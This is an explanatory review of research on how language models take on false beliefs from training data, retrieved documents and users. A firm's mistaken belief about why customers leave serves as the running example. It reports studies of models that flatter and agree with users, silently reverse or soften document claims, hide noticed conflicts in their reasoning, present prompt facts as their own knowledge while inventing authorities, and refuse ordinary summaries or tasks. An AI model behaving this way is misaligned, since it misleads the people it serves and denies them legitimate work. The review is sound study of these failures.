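The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the blatantly false claims but made little or no difference for the plausible ones. The model could recognize the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, but training on them still changed its answers. Only one approach prevented the effect for every class of claim. The researchers trained the model on chats that instructed it to pretend the claim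 was true, then tested it without that instruction.

If a firm stamps "superseded" on its old sales guide but leaves it in the training set, these results suggest that the stamp could do very little and that removing the guide would be safer. Caveats could have just as little effect. Microsoft's data preparation can separate a claim from a caveat such as the size of the survey behind it, but even keeping the two together might not be enough.

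In tests after training, the fine-tuned model received a detailed, authoritative account of the true facts through a simulated web search, and its belief in the false ones fell substantially. However, a model with no such training moved towards the falsehood about as readily when the search returned the false account. The correction therefore worked because models give great weight to detailed material in the prompt, whether or not it is right. Telling the fine-tuned model in conversation that the false claim conflicted with another known fact did little, and the model often gave a vague explanation to reconcile the two.

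### Assumptions that no document states

All of these training documents stated the claim outright. Many of an organization's assumptions are never written down but still affect what people write. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pick up a belief from text that almost never names it (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*).

One group of researchers took their idea from cognitive behavioral therapy. According to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, a person's core beliefs, such as "I am incapable", influence what they notice, how they explain events, and whether they try. The researchers collected 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, and had GPT-4o write short replies to questions like "What went through your mind?" Each reply reflected one of six core beliefs: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the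 opposite of one of these. They fine-tuned ten open models separately on each belief, using only about 343 replies. At most 1.2% of the replies contained a word that named the belief.

The researchers tested the models with a questionnaire that offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. They counted only types of question missing from the training data, such as why something had happened or how the model would cope. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time.

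The effect also extended to unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" replies answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. When the researchers removed the "I don't know" option, the two did equally well, so the training had changed how often the models gave an answer without changing their ability to answer correctly.

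Wu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Fine-tuning on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations didn't produce the shift. Fine-tuning on the half of the replies that made the belief harder to guess produced a smaller shift, but that shift spread to the other kinds of question in the same proportion. Presenting the replies as another person's thoughts or as worksheet examples reduced the spread by no more than half.

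Suppose the software firm fine-tunes an assistant on its account managers' replies to unhappy customers. The managers nearly always offer a discount and rarely ask whether the customer got the product running. They never state that customers leave because of price, but their replies make the most sense if that is true. The model might learn this false claim even though a search of the training data would not find it.

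That goes well beyond the experiment, which used synthetic replies and beliefs about the self. A belief about customers may not spread in the same way, and the researchers didn't test how the models responded to contrary evidence. They found that mixing in replies written from a different belief diluted the effect more than mixing in neutral ones. So if some account managers suspect that setup is the problem and their replies reflect this, including those replies might help more than adding the same number of messages about invoices.

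### Smaller, older and contradictory archives

The experimental documents were written to agree with one another, whereas a real archive is usually smaller, covers many years, and contains contradictions. No known study has fine-tuned a model on a real company's archive and measured which of the archive's mistakes the model learned, but several experiments test parts of the problem.

When training texts contain two answers to the same question, a model may learn both. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports on four models fine-tuned on conflicting facts. One model, GPT-2 XL, gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Without a conflict, the models gave the single answer a probability between 0.60 and 0.66. If the firm's archive contained conflicting explanations, some pointing to price and others to setup, the assistant might give one employee the first and a colleague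 the second, and neither would learn that the documents disagree.

It also matters whether the mistakes agree with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct answer's share of the probability:

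Share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong answers a combined 0.2, the correct answer's share is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. A model that only reproduced how often each answer appeared in training would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, scored 59.0%, so it had partly filtered them out. When every error followed from the same false rule, it scored 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the length of the answers. With one other false rule, the score was 55.6%, which favors the truth, for reasons that remain unclear. These were tiny models doing arithmetic, and nobody was fine-tuning an existing assistant. Still, a misconception is almost by definition a consistent error, and the result suggests that five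 documents repeating the same wrong explanation might do more harm than five documents with different ones.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on real Facebook posts containing a false claim about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, on corrected versions of those posts, or on neutral text. In each case, 100 passages made up 1.76% of the training text. The false posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related offenses, but had charged only 24 over fires they believed were lit deliberately.

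They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, the model claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answered prompts that never mentioned arson. The answers often left out the number 183 but kept the story about arrests, so a check for the exact figure would have missed many of the false claims. The rate varied a lot between training runs, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12.

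Another experiment in the same paper suggests that not every false statement a model learns will affect its other tasks. Eight models trained on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. A simple program then chose a capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of cities. It picked the false capital just 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted affected other tasks much more, probably because their training documents were varied and gave reasons and consequences, while the capital experiment used bare sentences. Company documents are more like those of Slocum and colleagues in this respect.

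Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. Some models still favored the true capital when asked directly, but their yes-or-no answers led the program to the false one. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but didn't fully correct the decisions. If the software firm retrained its assistant on a corrected wiki page, the assistant might name setup as the cause and still recommend discounts.

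In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested how wrong examples in training data affect a model's performance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the examples correct. They report that performance recovered reliably once at least half were correct. They describe the effect of 10% to 25% wrong examples as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, a vendor of AI training services. The examples were curated, and the test measured overall performance in a field, so the 50% figure gives little guidance about a single mistake that many documents repeat.

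The bushfire result shows that a small amount of text can be enough for a partial effect. The false posts made up 1.76% of 256,000 tokens, or about 4,500 tokens, several hundred times less than the 1 to 5 million that Slocum and colleagues needed. But Slocum and colleagues used a different standard. They looked for a belief that the model would apply widely and defend, while the bushfire result was a claim that appeared in 42% of answers.

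For an organization, the share of text that is wrong is probably better measured on each question than across the whole archive. Suppose the software firm's archive has 10 million tokens, of which 10,000 are about why customers leave, and all of those wrongly give price as the reason. Only 0.1% of the archive is wrong, but the archive contains no other answer to that question.

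## What a model accepts from retrieved documents and instructions

The software firm may never fine-tune its assistant. If the assistant only searches the archive, the claim about price reaches it through the prompt, again for each question. This kind of mistake is easier to remove than one in the model's weights, but someone has to notice it first. Whether anyone notices depends on which passages the search returns and how the model presents them.

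### From a question to ten passages

Suppose the new product manager types, "What discount would stop customers leaving over price?" The question already contains the mistake, so the search will look for text about discounts, price and departing customers, which the firm has plenty of. "Why do customers leave?" is more neutral, but it still mostly matches documents where somebody has summarized the reasons. To find the complaints about setup, the manager might have to ask what customers struggled with in their first week, and few people would ask that unless they already suspected setup was the problem.

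*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) describes 3,610 search questions for testing retrieval, each altered in one of three ways. Some rest on a false premise, some include a false belief that the asker sincerely holds, and some contain an irrelevant sentence. The manager's question would belong to the first group.

The system then ranks the firm's passages against the question. Keyword search scores a passage higher if it contains more of the question's words, especially rare ones. Vector search converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Both methods measure how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is true.

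*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these methods miss. The researchers generated about 500,000 documents, mostly chat threads and emails, for an invented technology company called Redwood Inference, and wrote 500 questions about them. Keyword and vector search each returned ten documents per question. A third system, an AI agent, browsed the files with search commands for up to ten minutes. The table gives recall, the percentage of the needed documents that each system found.

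| Kind of question | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with some wording in common with the document | 77.7 | 48.6 | 61.7 |
| Phrased to share few words with the document | 43.2 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Answerable only from several documents together | 46.5 | 33.4 | 59.0 |
| All questions with known source documents | 68.4 | 46.0 | 55.8 |

The second row matters most here. A support ticket that reads "import stuck at 40%, third time today" has no words in common with "Why do customers leave?", whereas the sales guide probably uses almost the same words as the question. When questions and documents used different words, even the best method missed more than half of the needed material. Vector search, which is supposed to handle this case, did worst. Sun and colleagues suspect that its underlying models, trained on public text, handle company jargon poorly. Both keyword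 and vector search found less as the collection grew from 5,000 documents to the full set.

These questions didn't test whether a search finds evidence against a popular belief. But at the software firm, that evidence is scattered across tickets written in customers' own words, and these systems often missed that sort of material.

The limit on the number of passages makes this worse. If each of the five documents on price supplies two good matches, they fill all ten places, and forty tickets about setup never reach the model. Even if two tickets are included, they are individual complaints alongside eight confident summaries.

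Cutting documents into passages can also separate a claim from its caveats, as can preparing them for fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues wrote 40 questions that require combining distant parts of one long document, partly to catch cases where one section seems to answer the question but another rules that answer out.

By this point the model may have ten passages that agree and no sign that others exist. It can check them only against its prior knowledge.

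### When the passages contradict what the model knows

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) examines how often wrong passages cause a model to stop giving a correct answer. The study tested two older models, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 questions from a set built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama answered 49. Yigit-Sert then asked the questions again with three passages in the prompt and counted how many of those correct answers each model no longer gave.

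When given three wrong passages, GPT-4o abandoned 57% of its correct answers and Llama abandoned 56%. With one wrong passage and two correct ones, they abandoned 42% and 48% respectively. In one case, one of the two models first put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion, then changed its answer to 97 billion after reading misleading passages.

However, GPT-4o and Llama also abandoned 38% and 42% of their correct answers, respectively, when all three passages were supposed to be correct. Yigit-Sert had taken those passages from Wikipedia with an automatic search and had not checked each one, so some were probably incomplete or irrelevant. An answer also counted as wrong if it just left out the right fact. Wholly wrong passages raised these rates by about 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama, so their effect was much smaller than the full 57% and 56%.

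Yigit-Sert rated how confidently each answer was worded, from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). For both models, wrong answers based on wrong passages scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers based on correct ones. The errors with correct passages must therefore have averaged about 0.4 or less, so many of them were probably hedged, perhaps remarks that the passages didn't settle the matter. The errors with wrong passages were mostly flat assertions, which are more likely to mislead an employee.

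*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier experiments that got different results on how often models keep their trained answer when a passage contradicts it. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that swapping a name leaves the passage slightly incoherent, which makes models less likely to follow it. A board presentation on price has no such flaw, so it more closely resembles the fluent passages.

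Jeripity Venkata also ran new tests on more recent models, using 450 questions such as who directed a particular film. Each prompt contained one sentence with a wrong answer. The table shows how often three of the models adopted that answer. The last two rows come from a smaller test with 100 questions.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence appears before the question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
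| The model has already given its own answer, then sees the sentence | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| The prompt tells the model to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The prompt warns that the document may contain errors and tells the model to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% |

The instructions made far more difference than the choice of model. Two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, responded less to the instructions and still adopted the wrong answer 51% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A model that follows a lone sentence 98% of the time isn't necessarily gullible, because people who put a sentence before a question usually want the model to use it. The scoring was based only on names in the answers, so it can't show how often a model gave the document's answer but expressed doubt about it.

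The Bloomberg pilot's instruction to answer only from the supplied documents belongs in the third row, and it removes nearly all of the model's resistance to mistakes in the files. The instruction in the fourth row wouldn't solve the software firm's problem either, because the model has no prior information about why these customers left. At best it has useful general knowledge, such as that one small survey is weak evidence.

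### Whether the model mentions the conflict

Whether the model mentions a conflict matters more to an employee than which answer it picks. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured this in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five models could reliably answer, and had another model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

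The researchers began with multiple-choice questions, combining their own set of conflicts with two existing ones. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. The models usually chose the document's answer, except on a set with openly absurd claims, which they resisted more easily. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and followed the document anyway.

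Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often noted the conflict in their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer, but left it out of the answer. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so an employee might never learn of the conflict. Claude mentioned conflicts more often in its answer than in its reasoning.

Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks. In one, a user pastes in an article and asks for help updating an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds. The article describes a patient who needs a needle to drain blood pressing on the heart, but it recommends draining the space around the lungs instead. GPT-5.4 tended to do such tasks and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. The other three models were about as willing to use the false document for an official protocol as for private study notes.

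The more plausible the false claim, the less often the models flagged it. They flagged the least plausible claims nearly every time and the most plausible ones about a quarter of the time. The models in this study knew the right answers, so an assistant that doesn't know the facts about a firm's customers would probably object even less often to a plausible false claim about them. Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, and a prompt that asked the models to report conflicts might raise these rates.

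### Official-looking sources

A document's apparent credibility made no clear difference to whether a model learned its false claim during fine-tuning, but it does seem to matter when the document is in the prompt.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions, sometimes with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. For the five open models, Kumar and Chopra also varied the note's wording while keeping the wrong answer the same. A tentative suggestion overturned the fewest answers, and a "verified" source overturned the most.

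Kumar and Chopra also compared the note with a user who claimed to be an expert. In most models, the note was more persuasive. The two seem to work partly through different mechanisms. The researchers found patterns in the models' internal numbers that went with each kind of influence, and removed one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the pattern for sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the pattern for users cut agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and agreement with a wrong user by 42. So training a model to challenge its users does not necessarily teach it to question documents.

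So a retrieval system that marks the wiki as "verified" or "approved" may make the assistant less likely to question anything in it, including claims that no approval process checked. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that when sources conflict, 13 open models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from people and social media, although repeating the less credible claim could reverse this (a later section discusses repetition). An assistant with the same preference would favor the software firm's quarterly review over a support agent's chat message, even though the chat message is right.

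One result on institutional framing is less relevant to this problem than it might seem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69% when Lee added that the answers came from a community-college biology final, but saying they came from a written survey had no such effect.

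The label was true, and Lee suggests that the model may have mistaken information about the setting for information about the writers. This suggests that accurate background can make a model's judgment worse. But the test used only three texts, none of the other five models showed a statistically significant drop, and no model was asked to accept or reject a claim, so the result isn't evidence that a company's letterhead makes its mistakes more convincing to a model.

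### "Your documents say" and "it is the case"

If the assistant repeats the claim about price, it can attribute the claim to the sales guide or assert it as fact. "According to your sales guide, customers leave mainly because of price" is true because the guide contains that claim, but without the attribution the sentence is false.

The attributed version also lets the manager open the guide, see who wrote it and ask how they knew. The unattributed version sounds as if someone has looked into the matter, so the manager may take it as independent confirmation. A link at the end helps, but many readers won't follow it, and the sentence still presents the claim as fact.

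By default, models seem fairly good at naming the prompt as their source when they go along with a false fact in it. Qwen3-8B without special training nearly always did so. But in a smaller side experiment by Sutradhar and Roger, the same model went along with the fact in 30% of all responses and failed to name the source in 8%, or roughly one in four of the times it complied.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model for safety research that would assert false facts from its prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt. On simple questions, the original model asserted these facts as its own knowledge at a rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. One trained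 model invented supporting authorities for a false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated.

The effect had limits. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned to go along with the facts about 90% of the time but left out the source in at most 20% of cases. The trained Qwen3-8B cited its source more often when the fact came as a news article or policy document instead of a single sentence. It also did so more often for facts about events after its original training data ended, because it had no knowledge of its own about them. A model would similarly lack knowledge of a firm's private affairs, so it may cite its source more often for those too.

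A firm might train its assistant to do some of this by accident. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt, and the model then attributed the fact even less often, including when it came from a policy document. If employees rate "Price is the main reason" above "The sales guide gives price as the main reason" because it is shorter and sounds more certain, training on those ratings would reward something similar. Nobody has tested whether ordinary user ratings have this effect.

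The kind of document may matter too. Luo and colleagues found that the more formal the supplied document was, the harder it was to tell which parts of an answer came from it and which came from the model.

### When the model quietly changes what a document says

An assistant can also fail by refusing to repeat what it has read. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one and contradicted it in the other. A faithful summary had to report the claim as written, but could openly add a separate disclaimer.

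All 22 model versions tested were less faithful to documents they disagreed with, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Some weakened "confirmed" to "alleged", and some reported the opposite of what the document claimed without indicating the change. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim in 6.2% of summaries of safety-related documents after its first stage of fine-tuning, and in 46.9% after a later stage that trained it on preferred and rejected answers.

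Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but mostly because of refusals rather than reversals. On the safety-related documents, it refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Zahraei and colleagues count both as unfaithful, although only a refusal is obvious to the reader.

The documents were also unusually assertive, each presenting its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. When the researchers gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals fell to 2 in 4,592 responses. The models softened the claims instead.

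Models seem to do this only when they are confident the document is wrong. On historical, moral and political questions without a settled answer, the gap was close to zero. The software firm's assistant is therefore unlikely to rewrite the claim about price, but it might well rewrite a document about the health effects of a product, or a safety procedure that contradicts common advice.

If the assistant silently corrected the board presentation, summarizing it as "customers leave for several reasons, including setup", the summary would be more accurate than the presentation. But the manager would conclude that the board already knew about setup, and nobody would correct the slide. The assistant could also be wrong, because its general knowledge may be out of date or may not apply to this firm, and a manager who can't see the change can't catch the error.

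Copying the document's claim faithfully without comment leaves the manager no better off, because any doubts the model has stay hidden. The model should instead report what the document claims, then separately add any reason to doubt it. For example, it could write, "The board presentation gives price as the main reason. It doesn't explain how anyone established this, and I haven't seen the support tickets." How much the model needs to say about its doubts depends on the request. Someone who asks for a summary mainly needs an accurate one, while someone who asks whether to offer a discount needs to know how strong the evidence is.

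Zahraei and colleagues told fifteen models to be faithful to the documents and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. Most became more faithful, but five became less so. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction banned the disclaimer, and the model's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points on one group of safety-related documents. A firm that gives its assistant a similar instruction could lose the disclaimer, which is the most useful part of the answer.

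### What company-knowledge benchmarks score

The benchmark by Sun and colleagues doesn't reward assistants for pointing out such doubts, though a benchmark could. It scores whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, how many of the expected facts it includes, how many of the needed documents the system found, and how many irrelevant ones it returned. The reference answers come from the company's own documents or, for broad questions, from the company description used to generate those documents.

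Two of the ten question types come close to testing for mistaken beliefs. In 20 questions, two documents contradict each other because the researchers copied one and changed some of its facts. The right answer is in the document that replaces the other. This tests whether an assistant can find the current version, which is the right test for a refund policy. Another 20 questions have no answer in the files, and the assistant has to recognize that. All three systems got all 20 of these right.

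None of the ten types covers a document that is current, undisputed and wrong about the world. Adding one to this benchmark would be hard because Redwood Inference is fictional, so there are no outside facts, such as why customers left, to check the documents against.

If the software firm built a test like this from its own archive, the answer key could again include the mistake about price. An assistant that attributed the price explanation to the documents and expressed doubt about it could still pass, since the scoring allows extra context, but it would get no more credit than one that repeated the mistake.

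## How assistants come to agree with the people and institutions they serve

So far the claim about price has reached the assistant through the firm's documents. It can also come from the person asking. If the product manager types "We lose customers because we're too expensive, right?", the assistant may agree mainly because the manager seems to expect it. Researchers call this sycophancy: a model's tendency to fit its answer to the views or wishes of the person asking, at the expense of accuracy. Where a misconception is widespread, most of the people asking already believe it, so a sycophantic assistant will keep confirming it. (A later section covers how to tell sycophancy from a belief the model has absorbed.)

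### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train assistants partly on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A separate preference model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the assistant to write responses that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to pick responses that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

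The best-known case for this explanation is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When users suggested a wrong answer and added that they were "really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users challenged an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful responses.

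Later work makes the explanation look weaker still. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data (35.5% versus 24.9%) and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The paper also points out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, and the preference for agreeable responses was often strongest where the user deserved agreement.

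But the average combines raters with very different preferences. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. This dependence on who does the rating is a problem for a firm that trains its assistant on its own employees' ratings.

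Some developers use a language model instead of people to score responses, and the scoring instructions can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model using criteria that emphasized or suppressed each of 20 values. On average, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the criteria emphasized the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The difference is modest, and the team had picked values that seemed likely to increase sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some criteria increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

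### Open agreement, false premises and missing objections

An assistant can be sycophantic without telling the manager "Yes, it's price." If the manager asks for a discount plan to stop customers leaving and the assistant just writes one, it has accepted the false premise that they are leaving because of price. Or suppose the manager asks for comments on a finished proposal, and the assistant's search has returned two tickets about setup. If it comments only on the layout and wording, it has left out the most important objection. Both responses look like ordinary help, and neither contains a claim about price that the manager might question.

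An assistant can accept a false premise even when it is able to identify the correct answer. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could match to the right poet, then asked for analyses in prompts that named the wrong poet. The assistants frequently used the wrong attribution in their analyses without correcting it.

Deciding when silence counts as sycophancy is harder, because an assistant that questioned every premise would be useless. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions: the user expresses or implies a view, the response moves towards it, and the move makes the response less sound, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Warmth or politeness alone doesn't count. By this test, the discount plan is sycophantic if the assistant had reason to doubt the premise and would have mentioned it to someone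 with no stated view. The researchers have tried their scheme on only 48 examples, and the third condition still requires judgment.

Flattery may be a separate problem from agreeing with false claims. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that several open models had different internal patterns of numbers for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Strengthening or weakening one pattern changed the matching behavior and left the others nearly unchanged. An assistant that flatters users less than it used to may therefore still agree with false claims as often as before.

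### How often models side with the user

In the most prominent study of sycophancy, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined how often models affirm what a user has done or plans to do. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, 3,027 requests for advice and compared the responses with human ones. The human advice came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to a preprint under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

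The AI models affirmed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as the human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The abstract reports that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", and Fortune (2026) gave the figure in much the same way. Read as a relative increase, that figure would put the models at about 58%. But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, and those differences average 48, so the gap is in percentage points.

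Press reports on individual models support this reading. A chart caption in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* puts the lowest model 38 percentage points above the human baseline and the highest 55 points above. With a baseline of 39%, that makes 77% and 94%. The Jerusalem Post also gives 94% for the highest model.

These rates count only responses that clearly took a side. The typical model did so in about 885 of the 3,027 cases, so its 87% endorsement rate applies to those cases, not to everything users described.

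In a harder test, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a personal dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who received affirmation rated themselves as more in the right by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship. In messages to the other person, 50%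 of those who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

People also preferred the affirming replies and trusted their source more. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the reply's effect on their judgment. Many participants described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", and the effect was stronger in people who saw the adviser as more objective. The manager at the software firm similarly mistakes agreement for a neutral assessment.

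The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The researchers found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, which suggests that an assistant that writes the discount plan without comment might also strengthen the manager's belief. But the experiments were about quarrels between people, and a manager may be less attached to a theory about customers than to the belief that they behaved well.

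### What a memory of the user changes

Most tests of sycophancy start with an empty conversation, but workplace assistants often have past chats or stored notes about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit, each from a person who had been judged to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

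The models answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile, which summarized the student based on those chats. The table shows the rate without background and the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No background | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
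| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points because they come from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in under a third of cases without a profile and in roughly three quarters with one.

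In three of the models, the profile had a larger effect than the chats it summarizes, even though it contains less information. Jain and colleagues suspect this happened because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. If so, a firm could reduce the problem by changing that instruction, without deleting the memory.

The study tested personal advice and memories of individuals, so we can only infer that its results apply to a company's shared memory. The study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is slightly more relevant because its 3,298 test messages also included factual claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A general note about the company might therefore do less harm than a note that the manager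 using the assistant has spent a month working on discounts. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used synthetic users and did not design the profiles to resemble company records.

### Corrections that readers miss

An assistant can disagree and still leave the employee's belief intact. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) examined how seven models respond when a user mentions a false statement while asking for something else. In one version, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms related to the statement. The models pushed back in 65.3% of responses across five languages. In 29.4% of all responses, they mixed the correction with affirmation, usually putting the affirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its responses.

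The corrections were also hard to find. Responses averaged almost 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any pushback. Much of that pushback was indirect, such as calling a false statement an "oversimplification".

The researchers then showed such responses to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated how accurate each statement was before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only a plain refutation without affirmation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. After reading one, English speakers still rated the false statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%, compared with 28.7% and 28.6% after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly corrected ratings. The paper doesn't establish why, and the Chinese group was also more highly educated.

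The manager at the software firm might ask for a pricing plan and get two pages that begin by praising the focus on price. The objection appears only on the second page, in a remark that "other factors, such as onboarding, may also play a role". This answer would get full marks on a test that checks only whether the assistant raised the objection, but the manager would probably still go ahead with the discount.

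A simple but partial fix is to make each response begin with "Wait a minute". When the researchers did this, the models pushed back more often, but some also began to challenge true statements.

### Rank, authority and the employer

An assistant may answer the same question differently for a junior analyst and a chief executive. The haystack study offers some evidence, because it varied both who was asking and where the false statement came from. Models pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. They also tended to refute students more openly than professors, but this difference may partly reflect their requests, since the students asked for search terms or study resources and the professors asked for academic papers.

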